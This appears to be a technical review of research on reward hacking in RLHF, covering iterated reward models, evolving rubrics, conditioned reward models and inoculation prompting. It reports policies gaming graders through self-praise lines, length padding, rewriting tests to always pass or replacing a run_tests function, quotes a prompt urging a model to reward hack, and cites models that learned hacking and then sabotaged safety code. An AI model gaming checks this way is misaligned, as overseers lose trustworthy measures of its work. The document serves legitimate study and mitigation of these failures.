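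After a single round, the policy collapsed if it moved too far from its starting point, and its average gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, with every method of combining the preference data. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed over the rounds. Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

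| Choice in each round | Options | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all data pooled | Pooling was best, especially at divergences of 50–200 |
| Reward model | Latest only, average or lowest score across rounds, or averaged weights | Little difference between small models, but average and lowest scores came close to data pooling with larger ones |
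| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend of earlier policies | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. A sample from all rounds, matched in size to the latest round, was only slightly better than the latest round alone. The advantage of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from having more labels, not from covering several policies.

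New answers help even when the number of labels stays the same. The latest-round option used as many labels as the first round and still prevented the collapse, which agrees with Anthropic's equal-sized comparison. Keeping the old labels as well helps more.

When training continued from the latest policy, with a reward model trained on a sample of pairs from all rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimisation makes a policy's answers less varied, so later training has less variety to work with. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever useful behaviour the policy had learned.

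Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy but got steady improvement over three stages. A likely reason is their KL penalty, which was 500 times as strong and probably kept the policy from becoming badly overoptimised between updates. The comparison is not clean because the two studies used different tasks and models.

Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because training pushes the policy towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of the trained reward model's scores with the gold distribution. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence, but less severely in later rounds.

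More rounds might not remove the remaining error. Ideally, training would end with a reward model that stays the same after a policy has optimised against it and annotators have judged the new answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that a standard proof that training converges to such a model requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't guarantee this, because a slightly higher reward for one kind of answer can lead the policy to write that kind almost every time.

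### New labels do not settle old disagreements

Wolf and colleagues' experiment measures how well new labels correct a reward model's mistakes. One gold model supplied every label, so the experiment can't test what happens when annotators have conflicting preferences.

Theories of online RLHF often assume that one hidden reward function explains every choice. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and gives an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the best policy under that function. When the algorithm selects which pairs to label, the bound is roughly proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve it. If annotators disagree, such a reward function may not exist.

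In the college-grant example, 80% of labels favour leaving out the grant. The standard error of that percentage is 4 points with 100 labels and 0.4 points with 10,000. The extra labels make the reward model's estimate of the 80–20 split more precise, but they do not show which students need the information.

Suppose the same chatbot also learns to praise its own answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) cites an earlier study in which policies often fooled the AI grader by adding lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". If students all dislike the boasting, a few dozen new labels could stop the reward model from rewarding it, but the disagreement about grants would remain.

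Online training could make that disagreement harder to notice. Once the policy stops mentioning grants, few new pairs mention them, so the students who need the information have little chance to vote for it. The Borda count also depends on which answers are compared, so the compromise between annotators could shift from round to round as the policy changes.

The fast path has a related weakness. Its labels agree because one team builds the pairs to remove a pattern it considers an exploit. This helps if the pattern is padding, but if it is detail that half the users want, the team has decided the dispute for them, and its small set of consistent labels could outweigh a much larger set that is evenly split.

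To handle both conflicts and exploits, a team needs to record the context of each new label. An anonymous annotator identifier may be enough at first. Pan and colleagues tested this on 80 MultiPref annotators, using each annotator's first one to eight choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to different criteria. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If someone prefers a clearer answer to a more accurate one and the two are otherwise equal, clarity must have the larger weight for that person. Each choice rules out more combinations of weights. If none is left, no fixed set of weights explains the person's choices. Pan and colleagues caution that weights consistent with past choices still need to be checked separately against new choices.

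Multi-objective online DPO puts the objective weights in the policy's prompt and scores new answers under many different weightings. However, its reward models stay fixed, so training does not correct them when the policy finds new exploits.

### Criteria that change during training

An alternative to retraining the reward model is to revise the written criteria it applies. In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

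total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights.

Criteria with negative weights describe faults and lower the reward when an answer has them.

Policies can exploit what a rubric leaves out, even if the grader applies it well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies' rubric scores rose while the overall quality of their answers, judged without the rubric, fell. On medical questions, training with a stronger grader reduced the decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so an answer could satisfy them while becoming less precise, relevant or concise.

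Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such omissions at every training step:

1. The current policy and a control policy each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads one answer from each policy and finds meaningful differences that the rubric does not cover. It turns them into new criteria and gives each one a weight.
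3. After eight such comparisons, the method removes duplicates, which typically leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current policy's answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO reinforces the answers that score above the group average.

OnlineRubrics resembles InternLM2's fast path, since both compare answers from different stages of training. But OnlineRubrics does this automatically at each step and changes the rubric instead of a reward model's weights. It also discards the new criteria afterwards, so it must search again the next time the same prompt appears.

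In one of Rezaei and colleagues' examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Because their scores are equal, GRPO does not favour either answer.

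Suppose the comparison adds 3 points for noting that the reaction is specific and 2 points for avoiding irrelevant detail. The answer that meets both criteria scores 14/14 = 1, and the other, which meets neither, scores 9/14, or about 0.64. Training will favour the first answer even though its claim of specificity is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Comparing two answers can identify a difference between them without showing that it is an improvement.

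Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The scores below come from separate test prompts and two public benchmarks.

| Training reward | Human rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
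| Plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the human-written rubrics on every measure, and comparing two answers generally worked better than examining one. On AlpacaEval, the reported gain over the starting model was 25 points, but only about 2 points after adjusting for length. Much of the improvement seems to have come from longer answers, the standard example of reward hacking. In separate training on science and mathematics, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for human rubrics, a difference of about four correct answers.

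Several newer methods keep a record of what training has revealed. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model updates the rubric after reading an analysis of the policy's recent behaviour. If the analysis shows an exploit, the language model rewrites the wording that allowed it and adds a penalty, which is stronger if the exploit has appeared before. *DR Tulu* (2025) used evolving rubrics to train a research assistant. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu's training kept adding negative rules for newly detected exploits.

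Criteria can also stop being useful because every answer meets them. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes these from its memory to make room for criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones. It keeps a base rubric and the grader fixed, which makes it harder for the policy and the standards used to judge it to drift together.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) shows how criteria can become more specific. For a problem about a rectangle, the rubric at step 50 mainly checked the outcome. By step 350, it named the equations y = 24 − x and A = 24x − x², which made partial credit easier to check. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria stating a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%.

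Other methods avoid revising criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random subset of criteria at each step so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding missing criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The distance between the ideal and actual training updates is then at most a constant times the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. If two criteria with weights 3 and 2 are missing, that total is 5, and adding the larger one to the rubric reduces it to 2.

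The argument requires one true set of weights for everyone. If Ana, who likes short answers, gives detail a weight of −2 and Ben gives it +2, no shared weight is correct for both. When o3-mini identifies one answer as more detailed, it must reward detail, penalise it or leave it out, and Ana and Ben need different choices. OnlineRubrics could treat them differently if the extractor and grader received each user's preferences, but the policy would need them too.

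## Does conditioning the reward model reduce reward hacking?

Cai and colleagues use the online rounds to reduce reward hacking and do not claim that conditioning reduces it. The two roles are easy to confuse because the abstract introduces COOL RLHF as a single strategy that "addresses conflicting human preferences and reward hacking". It is fair to credit both benefits to the method as a whole, but a summary that does so doesn't show which part is responsible for which benefit.

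The InternLM2 report has two ablations of its RLHF method, experiments that change or remove one component. One compared reward-model accuracy with and without system prompts. The other changed the starting weights of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Neither measured reward hacking, compared policies trained with and without reward-model conditioning, or compared one online round with three.

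Other parts of the procedure could also have limited hacking. PPO included a KL penalty, and the penalty on extreme scores kept rewards between −5 and 5, which limited the reward from any exploit. The team also released the checkpoints that did best on validation data, which would exclude a policy that collapsed late in training. Even if the released models hack very little, conditioning is only one of five possible reasons.

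### Why conditioning might help

Pooling creates errors that a policy can exploit. For an answer y in context c, let r_c(y) be its true value, r̄(y) the compromise that pooled labels would produce with unlimited data, and r̂(y) the reward model's actual score. The error is then

r̂(y) − r_c(y) = [r̄(y) − r_c(y)] + [r̂(y) − r̄(y)].

The bracket with r_c is the error from compromising between contexts. The other bracket is the reward model's remaining error, such as errors on kinds of answers that annotators never saw. If the labels within each context are sound, a reward model that uses the context correctly has no compromise error, but it can still have the remaining error.

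Suppose annotators compare answers that differ by 100 words. They prefer the longer answer 73% of the time for essays and the shorter one 73% of the time for code. If three quarters of the pairs are essays and the reward model can't distinguish them from code, about 62% of labels favour length, and the model learns to add 0.47 points per 100 words. A policy can then gain 1.4 points of reward by padding a code answer with 300 extra words, which lowers the answer's true value by 3 points. Conditioning on the domain would remove that incentive, but the policy could still pad essays far beyond the lengths that annotators compared.

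A written criterion might also rule out a shortcut directly, for example by telling the reward model to ignore length. When its principle concerned only accuracy, RewardAnything usually ranked a short correct answer above a long wrong one, but that test did not involve training a policy, which could have found new exploits.

These arguments are inferences, and their weakness is that many familiar exploits have little to do with conflicting preferences. Self-praise and empty padding are bad in nearly every context, so there is no obvious reason for a conditioned model to score them lower than an unconditioned one would.

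### Why it might fail or backfire

Once the context is fixed, a conditioned reward model is by definition an ordinary reward model for that context. A policy can therefore overoptimise it in the usual way.

Conditioning may also leave too little data for each context. If 100,000 preference pairs cover 50 contexts evenly, each context has only 2,000. The reward model can share what it learns between contexts, so the effective reduction is probably less than fiftyfold. But a rare context could still have too few pairs to show that, for example, the better answers were longer only by coincidence. This is also an inference, and the size of the effect is unknown.

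If the reward model ignores its context, as several did when researchers reversed the criterion, the old exploits still work. Choosing the wrong context can also create new ones. For example, if someone asks for a poem that explains how to rob a bank and the system applies its poetry prompt, the reward model may reward the rhymes without penalizing the robbery instructions.

InternLM2 chose the reward model's prompt from the query alone, so the policy could not influence which standard applied. Basing the choice on the answer as well would be riskier, because the policy might learn to open factual answers with "Here is a story" if that led to a standard that did not check facts. This failure is predicted from the design rather than observed.

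Wang and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey of reward hacking. They argue that scoring several attributes and writing explicit rubrics both narrow the loopholes available to a policy. Experiments support this more strongly for attributes than for rubrics.

### Training on preferences and attributes together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two kinds of output. One is an ordinary Bradley–Terry score. The other is a set of ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both are linear functions of the same internal features f, and the training loss adds their errors:

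loss = −log σ(w·f(chosen) − w·f(rejected)) + ‖W f(answer) − ratings‖².

Here w and W are the learned weights for the Bradley–Terry score and the ratings. The two terms can use different datasets. Because the outputs share features, learning to predict the ratings also changes the Bradley–Terry score. The method is called SMORM. Its F version uses only the Bradley–Terry score as the reward, and its M version averages that score with the ratings.

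In the main test, the reward models and the policy all started from the small Gemma 2B. The reward models learned from Skywork80K, a set of preference pairs, and SMORM also learned from human ratings in HelpSteer2. The team kept only rated examples that also appeared in the preference data, so SMORM had extra labels but no extra text. The policy's prompts came from Unified-Feedback, a different dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the gold scores.

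The team optimised answers using PPO and best-of-n sampling. They ran PPO with no KL penalty, so the policy could drift freely from the original. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so raising n from 1 to 405 raises the divergence from 0 to about 5.

| Reward model | Gold score during PPO | Gold score as n increased |
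|---|---|---|
| GRM, which also learns to generate text | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN, with separate outputs for quality and length | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate preference and rating models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but did worse than an ordinary reward model |
| SMORM, F and M versions | Highest | Highest |

When the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts came from the same dataset, PPO overoptimised the ordinary reward model. That model's score kept rising while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With SMORM, both scores rose throughout.

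The F version did about as well as the M version even though it doesn't use the ratings when scoring an answer, so the benefit seems to come from what the network learns in training. ODIN's poor PPO result suggests that separating out only length is not enough.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating is at least c times the Bradley–Terry score minus a constant ε. If c = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an answer with a score of 2 must have an average predicted rating of at least 0.7. One assumption is that ratings and preferences tend to rise together. The guarantee covers only predicted ratings, so a bad answer could still receive both a high score and high predicted ratings.

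Two supporting results have similar problems and are weaker evidence than the gold scores. The policy's answers improved on all five attributes under SMORM, but only in complexity and verbosity under the ordinary reward model. However, these figures came from SMORM's own rating output. GPT-4o also preferred policies trained with SMORM to those trained with ordinary reward models in 71–76% of comparisons on 500 prompts, but it was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

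The amount of reward hacking also depended on the reward model's base model. With reward models built from Mistral 7B and prompts from the unfamiliar dataset, there was no clear hacking even with the ordinary reward model, but SMORM still produced higher gold scores.

SMORM predicts the attributes but takes no context as input, so every user gets the same score for the same answer. Its results show that labels for separate criteria can make a reward model harder to exploit, at least in small models. A conditioned model might benefit in the same way, since predicting preferences under many criteria could also force it to learn better features, but this is an inference from a different method.

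A reward model can also get this benefit without attribute labels or context. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) model the reward as a sum of hidden factors, each with a nonnegative strength and weight. Training pushes most of these towards zero so that the model relies on few features. They report substantially less overoptimisation than with strong baselines. An experiment on conditioning should therefore compare it with other ways of improving a reward model, as well as with the most basic reward model.

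### A few examples of a known bias

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces *PreferenceHack*, a benchmark that tests whether a few examples can teach a reward model to resist a particular bias. Each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, more neatly formatted or more positive in tone. The benchmark has three sets of text pairs and three of image descriptions, each with 80 examples for adaptation and 920 test pairs.

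The accompanying method leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It runs the examples through the model and averages the activity of the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. It then searches for the heads most useful for the task and inserts the averaged activity into them whenever the model scores a new answer. The examples therefore act as compressed context. The reward is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the answer meets the criterion.

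The table shows accuracy on the text pairs. All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Judge | Length | Format | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses an answer, no examples | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Chooses an answer, 8 examples in the prompt | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Probability of "Yes", no examples | 17.7% | 50.7% | 93.6% |
| Probability of "Yes", 80 examples inserted as activity | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
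| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |

Without examples, Qwen chose the longer wrong answer in all but 13 of the 920 length pairs. With the inserted examples, it chose the correct answer far more often. The examples helped LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model, much less. Its accuracy on length reached only 49.2%, which is no better than guessing and just 4 points above the same scoring method without examples.

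The benchmark's design makes the large gains hard to interpret. The biased answer is always wrong, so a reward model could get nearly every length pair right by scoring the shorter answer higher, regardless of accuracy. A policy trained against such a model might learn to write answers that are too short. A better test would include pairs in which the longer answer is correct.

PreferenceHack also measures only how reward models rank prepared pairs. It doesn't test whether a policy can find new exploits, and its examples involve the same kind of bias as the test pairs. Someone has to notice an exploit before making the examples, as with the repair pairs in Cai and colleagues' fast path. Conditioning on examples may be a quick and useful way to apply a known repair, but it doesn't identify new exploits.

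### Policies trained on written criteria

In a case study by Yu and colleagues, RewardAnything aligned a language model using only written principles. The more detailed measurements of reward hacking come from rubric-based training, in which the judge receives each prompt's rubric as context.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. Its main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the grading.

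Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its grader and calculated the share that all three newer models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

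Better grading was not enough to prevent reward hacking. After medical training with the strong grader, the three newer models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

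A possible cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include. As training went on, the policy met more of those criteria, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The judge can follow its context faithfully and still reward a worse answer, because the context is an incomplete description of what people want.

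Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases so that they could see exactly when hacking began. Their reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks with four different features. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following task, it began at step 116 when the bonus was for certain words, at step 301 for a particular format and at step 478 for self-praise.

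Exploits appeared earlier when they had accompanied good answers more often at the start of training. If longer answers are usually better within one narrow context, a policy may therefore discover padding sooner there than it would under a broad standard. This is my speculation, as no run varied the context to test it.

The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Training on the rubric score alone raised the medical benchmark result from 42.8 to 47.4, while adding the bonus lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks did not always reveal the harm. After instruction-following training, the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5) than the policy trained without a bonus (8.5). The bonus was independent of the rubric by design, so these runs cannot show whether a clear rubric would make a real judge less biased.

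*Rubric Dropout* also measured reward hacking. Its method omits random rubric criteria at each training step and grades all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward for Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold scores on separate benchmarks.

| Training | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
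|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With all criteria in place, the medical gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72. Removing criteria reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. Both versions used the same written rubrics, so the improvement came from varying the reward over time rather than from adding context.

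The rubric experiments show that conditioning doesn't always prevent reward hacking. They don't show whether it reduces hacking, because none of the main comparisons trained a matching policy with the same judge and no rubric. The rubrics might have made the decline smaller or larger.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare ordinary and conditioned reward models, with a fixed and an updated version of each. Wolf and colleagues' study of iterated RLHF compares only fixed and updated models, and it does not include conflicting preferences.

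HH-RLHF would be a suitable starting point. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Train one gold model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and keep both fixed.
2. Assign one of the two contexts to each prompt at random, so that the reward model cannot infer it from the conversation. The matching gold model labels the answers.
3. Train four policies, one for each combination of reward models. Every policy receives the context, but only the conditioned reward models do.
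4. Give all four combinations the same total number of labels. The fixed reward models get them all at the start, on the original policy's answers. The updated ones get them over several rounds, on new answers.
5. Throughout training, score each policy's answers with the gold model for the assigned context, and compare policies at the same KL divergence.

Every policy needs to be given the context because a policy without it has to compromise between conflicting preferences, whichever reward model is used. The number of labels should also be equal, since Wolf and colleagues found that much of the benefit of pooling data across rounds came from having more data.

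The results should separate the highest gold score from the later decline. Conditioning could improve answers from the beginning by removing a bad compromise, yet leave overoptimisation unchanged. These invented scores illustrate the difference:

| Reward model | Fixed: highest → final | Updated: highest → final |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 → 35 | 52 → 48 |
| Conditioned | 60 → 47 | 63 → 60 |

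Here conditioning raises the highest score by about 10 points but reduces the decline by only 1 or 2, while updating reduces the decline by 10 or 11. Someone who compared only the ordinary fixed model with the conditioned updated one would see the final score rise from 35 to 60 but couldn't tell which change had reduced hacking. I expect real results to follow roughly this pattern, but that is a guess based on the separate experiments.

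The gold scores for helpfulness and harmlessness should also appear separately, since an average could hide a collapse in one of them. Each combination needs several random seeds, because a single run may collapse by chance.

Researchers could make the experiment more informative by planting a known exploit in the initial labels, such as a small preference for self-praise, and recording when each policy began to use it. They could also train a conditioned reward model with shuffled contexts. If hacking fell as much with shuffled contexts as with the correct ones, the information in the context could not be the reason.

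## Does changing the policy's training context reduce reward hacking?

Developers condition a reward model to make its scores more accurate. Three newer methods leave a flawed reward unchanged and instead change the policy's prompt during training. The policy may still learn to exploit the reward, but ideally only under the training prompt, which developers stop using after training. MAESTRO and LambdaMix also give the policy a context, but that context describes what a user wants, and the policy should keep following it after training.

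Most experiments on these methods reward code for passing tests. They involve no human preferences, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF.

### Inoculation prompting

Some training data teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. For example, a set of Python solutions might show correct syntax but pass the tests by returning memorised answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model picks up less of the habit if its training prompts openly request it. The method has three steps:

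1. Add an instruction to each training prompt that requests the bad habit, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. Fine-tune the model on the original answers.
3. Remove the instruction before people use the model.

This could work because an instruction to cheat already makes a cheating answer likely, so training on that answer puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. In a hypothetical example, a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 2% under a plain prompt and 60% when the prompt requests cheating. The fine-tuning loss, −log p, is then 3.9 under the plain prompt and 0.5 under the modified one.

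The team tried the method on four tasks and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

| Training examples | Bad habit | Added instruction | Result once the instruction was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | Pass only that test | More correct solutions, less hacking |
| Ratings of restaurant reviews | Rating any review that mentions ambiance highly | Such reviews have higher ratings | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
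| Arithmetic with a user's proposed answer | Always agreeing | Treat the user's answer as correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse arithmetic |
| Persuasive replies on Reddit | Insults | Be mean and disrespectful | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies |

On the coding task, models trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems than the starting model, even though every training solution cheated. Models trained with unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, did much worse, so the instruction's meaning matters.

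In four of five comparisons, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. No instruction made it cheat before training, yet some still protected it, so the argument about the loss can't be the whole explanation.

Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement on the arithmetic task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

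### Cheating more during training

In reinforcement learning the policy learns from its own answers, so an instruction to cheat also gives it more cheating to learn from. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small test.

In each puzzle, the model must combine a set of numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns one Python file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes. A separate true reward, which isn't used in training, is 1 only if the solution solves the original puzzle. An answer that earns the training reward but not the true reward counts as hacking. One model rewrote the test so that it always passed. Another changed the target to 175, which it could make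 from its numbers.

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to contain hacks. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of test puzzles. The same model did not learn to hack without the fine-tuning.

To test inoculation, the team added a description of the loophole to the training prompt. Two models hacked at rates near 100% during training, but almost never after the description was removed. In the comparison of methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, inoculation also lowered the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered. This is likely because GRPO reinforces no answer over the others when they all hack the test and earn 1, so the model gets little training in arithmetic.

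Other remedies preserved performance better. Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true reward, about 0.78. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning, by cutting their reward from 1 to 1 − p, also worked. Even at the largest penalty, p = 0.75, the reward for a hack was 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure but less than the 1 for an honest success.

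These alternatives need a way to identify hacks. That was easy in Countdown-Code, where comparing the returned files with the originals reveals any tampering. Inoculation doesn't need a detector, but this version needed an exact description of the loophole. A team that can write that description can often close the loophole instead.

Inoculation was less reliable in *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which used LeetCode programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests, which the model could replace with its own version. Qwen3-4B almost never did this at first, but it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 training steps and eventually hacked 79% of test problems. In some inoculated runs, the model did little hacking by the end, but in others it learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model to pass the tests and described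 the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. A penalty based on a perfect detector kept hacking near zero and gave better coding performance than training without any loophole.

### Why a habit spreads to other prompts

Inoculation works only if the bad habit stays tied to the training prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., October 2026) proposes an explanation of when this happens. It suggests that a language model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant that appears when nobody gives it a role, which also influences its behaviour in other roles. If the training prompt evokes something close to the default, training changes this shared persona and the habit spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different role, the habit tends to stay with that role.

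To measure closeness, they averaged a model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts, once with each system prompt and once with none, and calculated the distance between the averages. They then trained 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong arithmetic and hacking tests. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

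The further a training context was from the default before training, the less the habits learned in it tended to spread to other contexts, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

An intervention supports a causal link. The team first used unrelated web text to train Qwen3-4B to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it to hack under that prompt, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage, meaning that hacking was about as common under other prompts as under Playful Mentor. Some of this drop could be a general effect of the extra training, because training the model to answer under Playful Mentor as it would under other roles also reduced narrowness, to between 7 and 12 points.

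Zhao and colleagues also compared several training methods in the LeetCode environment from *Steering RL Training*. The table gives the percentage of answers that were reward hacks under each of four system prompts, followed by accuracy averaged over those prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Programmer | None | Helpful assistant | Hacking forbidden | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
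| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8 | 41.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Inoculation | 42.7 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

Inoculation reduced hacking only modestly and lost the gain in accuracy. Its hacking rates varied widely, with standard deviations between 10 and 17 points.

The persona-preserving penalty is the team's own method. It trains the policy under one system prompt but applies a KL penalty to its answers with no system prompt:

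loss = GRPO loss under the training prompt + 0.05 × KL(policy ‖ original model, no system prompt).

An ordinary KL penalty constrains the policy under the training prompt, which also limits what it can learn about the task. The persona-preserving version constrains the policy less under that prompt. It still removed hacking there, perhaps because the policy rarely tried hacks, so the reward had few to reinforce. Accuracy on individual prompts varied by up to 6 points between runs, so the method's advantage over the ordinary penalty is less certain than the difference in hacking between it and inoculation.

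The prompts may partly explain the contrast with Countdown-Code, where inoculation almost eliminated hacking after training. There, Khalifa and colleagues described the exact trick, and the most protective prompt in *Steering RL Training* also included such a description. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar difficulty with complex traits. The only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the training data. If inoculation generally needs that much detail, it will help little against exploits nobody has noticed.

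### Limiting the damage at Anthropic

Inoculation may be more useful for limiting the consequences of hacking. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tests went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation substantially reduced this wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

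*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example prompt for this purpose. The prompt lists known tricks, such as ending a Python program before the tests run, and tells the model "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this helps developers find weak environments. Hacking then helps the developers, so learning to hack need not teach the model to act against them.

This evidence does not show that inoculation reduces hacking itself. Wong and colleagues point out that Anthropic's work did not examine whether the inoculated models still hacked after training or performed worse at their tasks. *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that developers should not use inoculation against reward hacking, because its real purpose is to stop bad habits from generalising.

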